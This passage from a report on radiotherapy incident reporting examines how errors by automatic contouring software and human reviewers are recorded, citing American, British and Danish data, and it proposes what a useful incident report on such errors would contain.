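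Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports and hospitals only 11. A manufacturer may hear about a user's mistake only when it hurts somebody, which would inflate the 56%. The reports also don't show that machine learning caused the problems, since a device with a neural network can fail in many other ways.

Five of the 13 radiotherapy reports described harm. In two, users accidentally altered the PTV, and the beam treated tissue outside the intended target. In another, a patient's position differed from the plan by 1 cm. The remaining two described overdoses. In one, a wrongly defined calibration curve affected seven patients. In the other, a manual override made the software treat the patient's body as water, which raised the dose by 10%.

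None of these five reports attributes the problem to a neural network drawing a wrong outline. This is only mildly reassuring because all five predate the current versions of Ethos, Limbus Contour and AutoContour.

### Wrong contours that reached patients

Published cases from adaptive treatment are rare. The most relevant one appears in the *RO-ILS Themed Report* (2024), an incident analysis by Clarity PSO, the organisation that handles RO-ILS data. A patient with pancreatic cancer was receiving MR-guided treatment in a few high-dose sessions. During adaptation, a covering physician failed to correctly contour the duodenum, which lay next to the target and received an unintended dose. Staff found the error after treatment had ended, in an audit of the adapted plan. Clarity PSO does not give the dose or say whether the patient was harmed.

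Clarity PSO treats this as a physician's contouring error and recommends better training, regular peer review and resisting pressure to rush. That advice is sensible, but the description leaves out how the contour was made. The physician may well have been correcting an outline that software had carried over from an earlier image. If so, the record describes two failures, the software's error and the missed correction, as a single human mistake.

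The pancreatic incident on Ethos that Forghani and colleagues recreated for team training was similar in that only a mid-treatment scan revealed the misdrawn target. In both cases, the people at the console approved the contours, and a later check found the problem. A clinic that never audits its adapted plans could have the same errors but report no incidents because it hasn't found them.

A near miss during ordinary planning shows how extra time can help staff catch a contouring error. In ASTRO's *RO-ILS Case Study 10*, a radiation oncologist mistakenly contoured a pancreatic tumour in the patient's stomach. A physicist doubted the location, found an MRI and a contrast-enhanced CT scan, and aligned them with the planning images. The oncologist agreed that the contour was wrong and moved it. Otherwise, the stomach would have received 65 Gy. The case study does not mention automatic contouring.

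The physicist could stop the work and look for better images, which is much harder with a patient on the couch. The physicist also had to be willing to challenge a physician's contour, which several physicists in the Houston tests had found uncomfortable.

RO-ILS probably holds more relevant cases than these. Clarity PSO found 164 reports on adaptive or MR-guided treatment among 36,583 collected from 2014 to March 2024. It had to search the written descriptions for words such as "adaptive", so it would have missed reports that used other wording. The fixed fields are less useful because, across all the specialised treatments in the analysis, 64% of reports had "other" or nothing in the field for the type of problem.

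### The British figures

The British system is larger and covers every NHS radiotherapy provider. The UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9* counts 25,831 events in 2024 and 2025, or about 6.4 per 1,000 attendances. An event can be anything from a wrongly booked appointment to a missed tumour. The agency classed 97% as having little or no effect on patients.

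Of these events, 525 (2.0%) had target and organ delineation as their main code. The UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49* (2026) gives a similar share for December 2025 to March 2026, 94 of 4,277 reports (2.2%). The agency added issue 50 to its *Safer radiotherapy* page on September 25, 2026.

Of the 525 delineation events, 52, or about 10%, involved an actual incident, compared with 45% of all 25,831 events. Staff caught another 232 delineation events before they could affect treatment, and the remaining 241 were breaches of procedure that did not directly affect it.

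| | Delineation events | All events |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 52 (10%) | 11,528 (45%) |
| Caught in time | 232 (44%) | 6,020 (23%) |
| Other breaches of procedure | 241 (46%) | 8,283 (32%) |

One explanation is that the checks before treatment work well for contours. Another is that the contour errors they miss are rarely noticed. The most common event was a problem producing an image at the treatment machine, and 63% of these problems involved equipment or network failures. Staff are almost certain to notice when a scanner stops working, but a session with a truncated target looks normal. The British data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the duodenum case, which was found only through an audit, suggests that the second accounts for some of the difference.

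### Whether the codes can identify AI

Since May 2025, British clinics have been able to use code D10 in the UK Health Security Agency's *National patient safety radiotherapy event taxonomy* to mark an event as involving online adaptation. Code D09 marks treatments in which the plan is chosen from a library. Only 5.5% of reports included a treatment code in May 2025, rising to 41.7% in December.

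Of the 2,366 reports with a treatment code, at most 43 concerned online adaptation (code D10), because D10 was not among the eight most common codes and the eighth appeared 43 times. This low number may mainly reflect how few British clinics adapt online and how few reports had a code at all.

Incidents involving AI are harder to find because automatic contouring shares code 11i with contours drawn by hand, wrongly expanded volumes, unsuitable margins and missed peer review. None of the 11 pathway codes added in the latest revision is for AI, and the lists of contributory factors and treatment types do not include it either. The codes therefore do not show how many of the 94 delineation reports involved software. An analyst would have to read the descriptions, which may not mention it.

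Denmark's code list, *Classification of Unintended Events in Radiotherapy*, has separate codes for AI in contouring (8G), AI in planning (9G) and online adaptation (11V), but staff have to choose a single code for each event. If a contouring network leaves out part of a target during an online session, the reporter could choose the code for AI, for target volumes or for online adaptation, and the coding would leave out the other two facts. The British scheme lacks these AI codes but allows several codes per event, so adding them would let clinics record the role of AI alongside other details of the event.

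### Why few reports don't mean few errors

The number of reports depends heavily on how willing people are to send them. British providers submitted between 12 and 2,242 each over the two years. Clinic size explains some of that range, but a department with 12 reports is unlikely to be the safest in the country. Total reports rose by 16.8% from the previous two years while attendances rose by 4.9%, which the UK Health Security Agency takes as a sign of better reporting. That seems likely, but by the same reasoning, a fall in reports would not show that treatment had become safer.

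Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Danish centres reported 339 events in 2025 for more than 240,000 fractions, or about 1.4 per 1,000. That is less than a quarter of the British rate, but the two systems count different things, so the difference is very weak evidence about which country's treatment is safer.

The records also don't show how often clinics use the software. The 164 American reports on adaptive and MR-guided treatment would amount to about 8 per 1,000 sessions if they came from 20,000 sessions, but about 0.8 per 1,000 if they came from 200,000. The rate can't be calculated from any incident system unless manufacturers or clinics also publish the number of sessions.

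Most contour errors never become incidents because staff correct them as part of their job and aren't expected to report each correction. If a network got worse after an update, staff might do more editing for months while the incident count stayed the same.

The invented example below follows the errors that reviewers miss at two clinics. The clinics have the same software and equally good reviewers, but only the second regularly audits its treated plans.

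| | No audits | Regular audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious target errors by the software (5%) | 500 | 500 |
| Missed by the reviewer (20%) | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed later (5% or 40%) | 5 | 40 |
| Reported (half of those noticed) | 2 or 3 | 20 |

Both clinics delivered 100 sessions with a seriously wrong target. The clinic that looks for its mistakes reports about eight times as many of them as the other, so it would seem more dangerous if clinics were ranked by reported incidents.

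Harm to patients is unlikely to reveal the missing errors, because it can take years to appear and looks like an ordinary result of the disease or its treatment. Suppose cancer returns in 10% of a clinic's patients within five years. A repeated contour error affects 2% of patients and doubles their risk. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have the error, and about four of them relapse instead of two. The clinic would expect 102 relapses instead of 100. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of

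√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5

so nobody would notice the extra two. A doctor who sees one of these patients would have little reason to reopen the contours from a session five years earlier.

Incident reporting systems are still useful for finding out how a failure happened. One good description of a software fault can help every clinic running the same version, even if nobody knows how often the fault occurs. Estimating that rate requires planted errors, edit logs and blind recontouring.

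### What a useful report would record

The most useful record for investigating an incident is the software's original contour, saved before anyone edits it. Comparing it with the approved contour and the finished plan shows where the error came from.

| Original contour | Approved contour | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Unchanged | The reviewer missed the software's error |
| Wrong | Better, but still wrong | The reviewer corrected too little |
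| Right | Wrong | The reviewer introduced the error |
| Right | Right, but a structure built from it is wrong | Later processing, as in the RayStation recall |

Without the original, the first three rows look identical, and the error will usually be recorded as the fault of the person who approved the contour. The duodenum case could belong in any of the three, and the remedy would depend on which. More training might help a reviewer who introduced the error, but a fault that the software repeats in other patients also needs to be reported to the manufacturer.

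An incident report should give the exact software version and state whether a network or deformable registration produced the contour. This lets the clinic find other patients who may have the same error, since a single cause can affect several people. Between December 2025 and March 2026, British clinics reported 80 events that each involved between 2 and 19 patients, according to the UK Health Security Agency. For adaptive treatment, the clinic should also check the same patient's other sessions.

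The report should also include the day's image and the approved planning contour, because an investigator can't judge the reported contour without them. If registration moved the target, the report should include the influencer contours as well, since the error may have started there.

The time the reviewer spent on the contours and the time from the first image to beam-on help show whether haste played a part. Reporters can't always judge this afterwards. Only 36% of the reports Clarity PSO analysed on specialised treatments named any contributing factor, and 21% of those mentioned rushing or a compressed schedule. Console timestamps would be more complete and save the reporter some work.

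A report to a national system can usually describe the reviewer by role and experience. It also helps to say whether they were covering for a colleague, as the physician in the duodenum case was. Including the reviewer's name would add little and might discourage people from reporting. The clinic can keep the name in its own records so it can ask the reviewer what they saw on the screen and why they accepted the contour.

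An incident report should state who found the error, how they found it and how many sessions the patient had already received. If the clinic found the error during an audit, the report should also state how many plans were audited. One error in 20 plans is far more worrying than one in 2,000, and an audit is one of the few sources of a meaningful denominator for an incident report.

Staff don't have time to report every edit. A workable rule would be to report any software error that, if the reviewer had accepted it, would have left part of the target outside the PTV or exceeded an organ's dose limit. This would include errors that the reviewer fixed in time, which current systems mostly fail to record. The console could fill in the version, contours and times automatically, leaving staff to describe what happened. The UK Health Security Agency already asks clinics to report equipment-related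 incidents to the regulator and the manufacturer as well as to the national system, and dangerous contour errors could be reported the same way.
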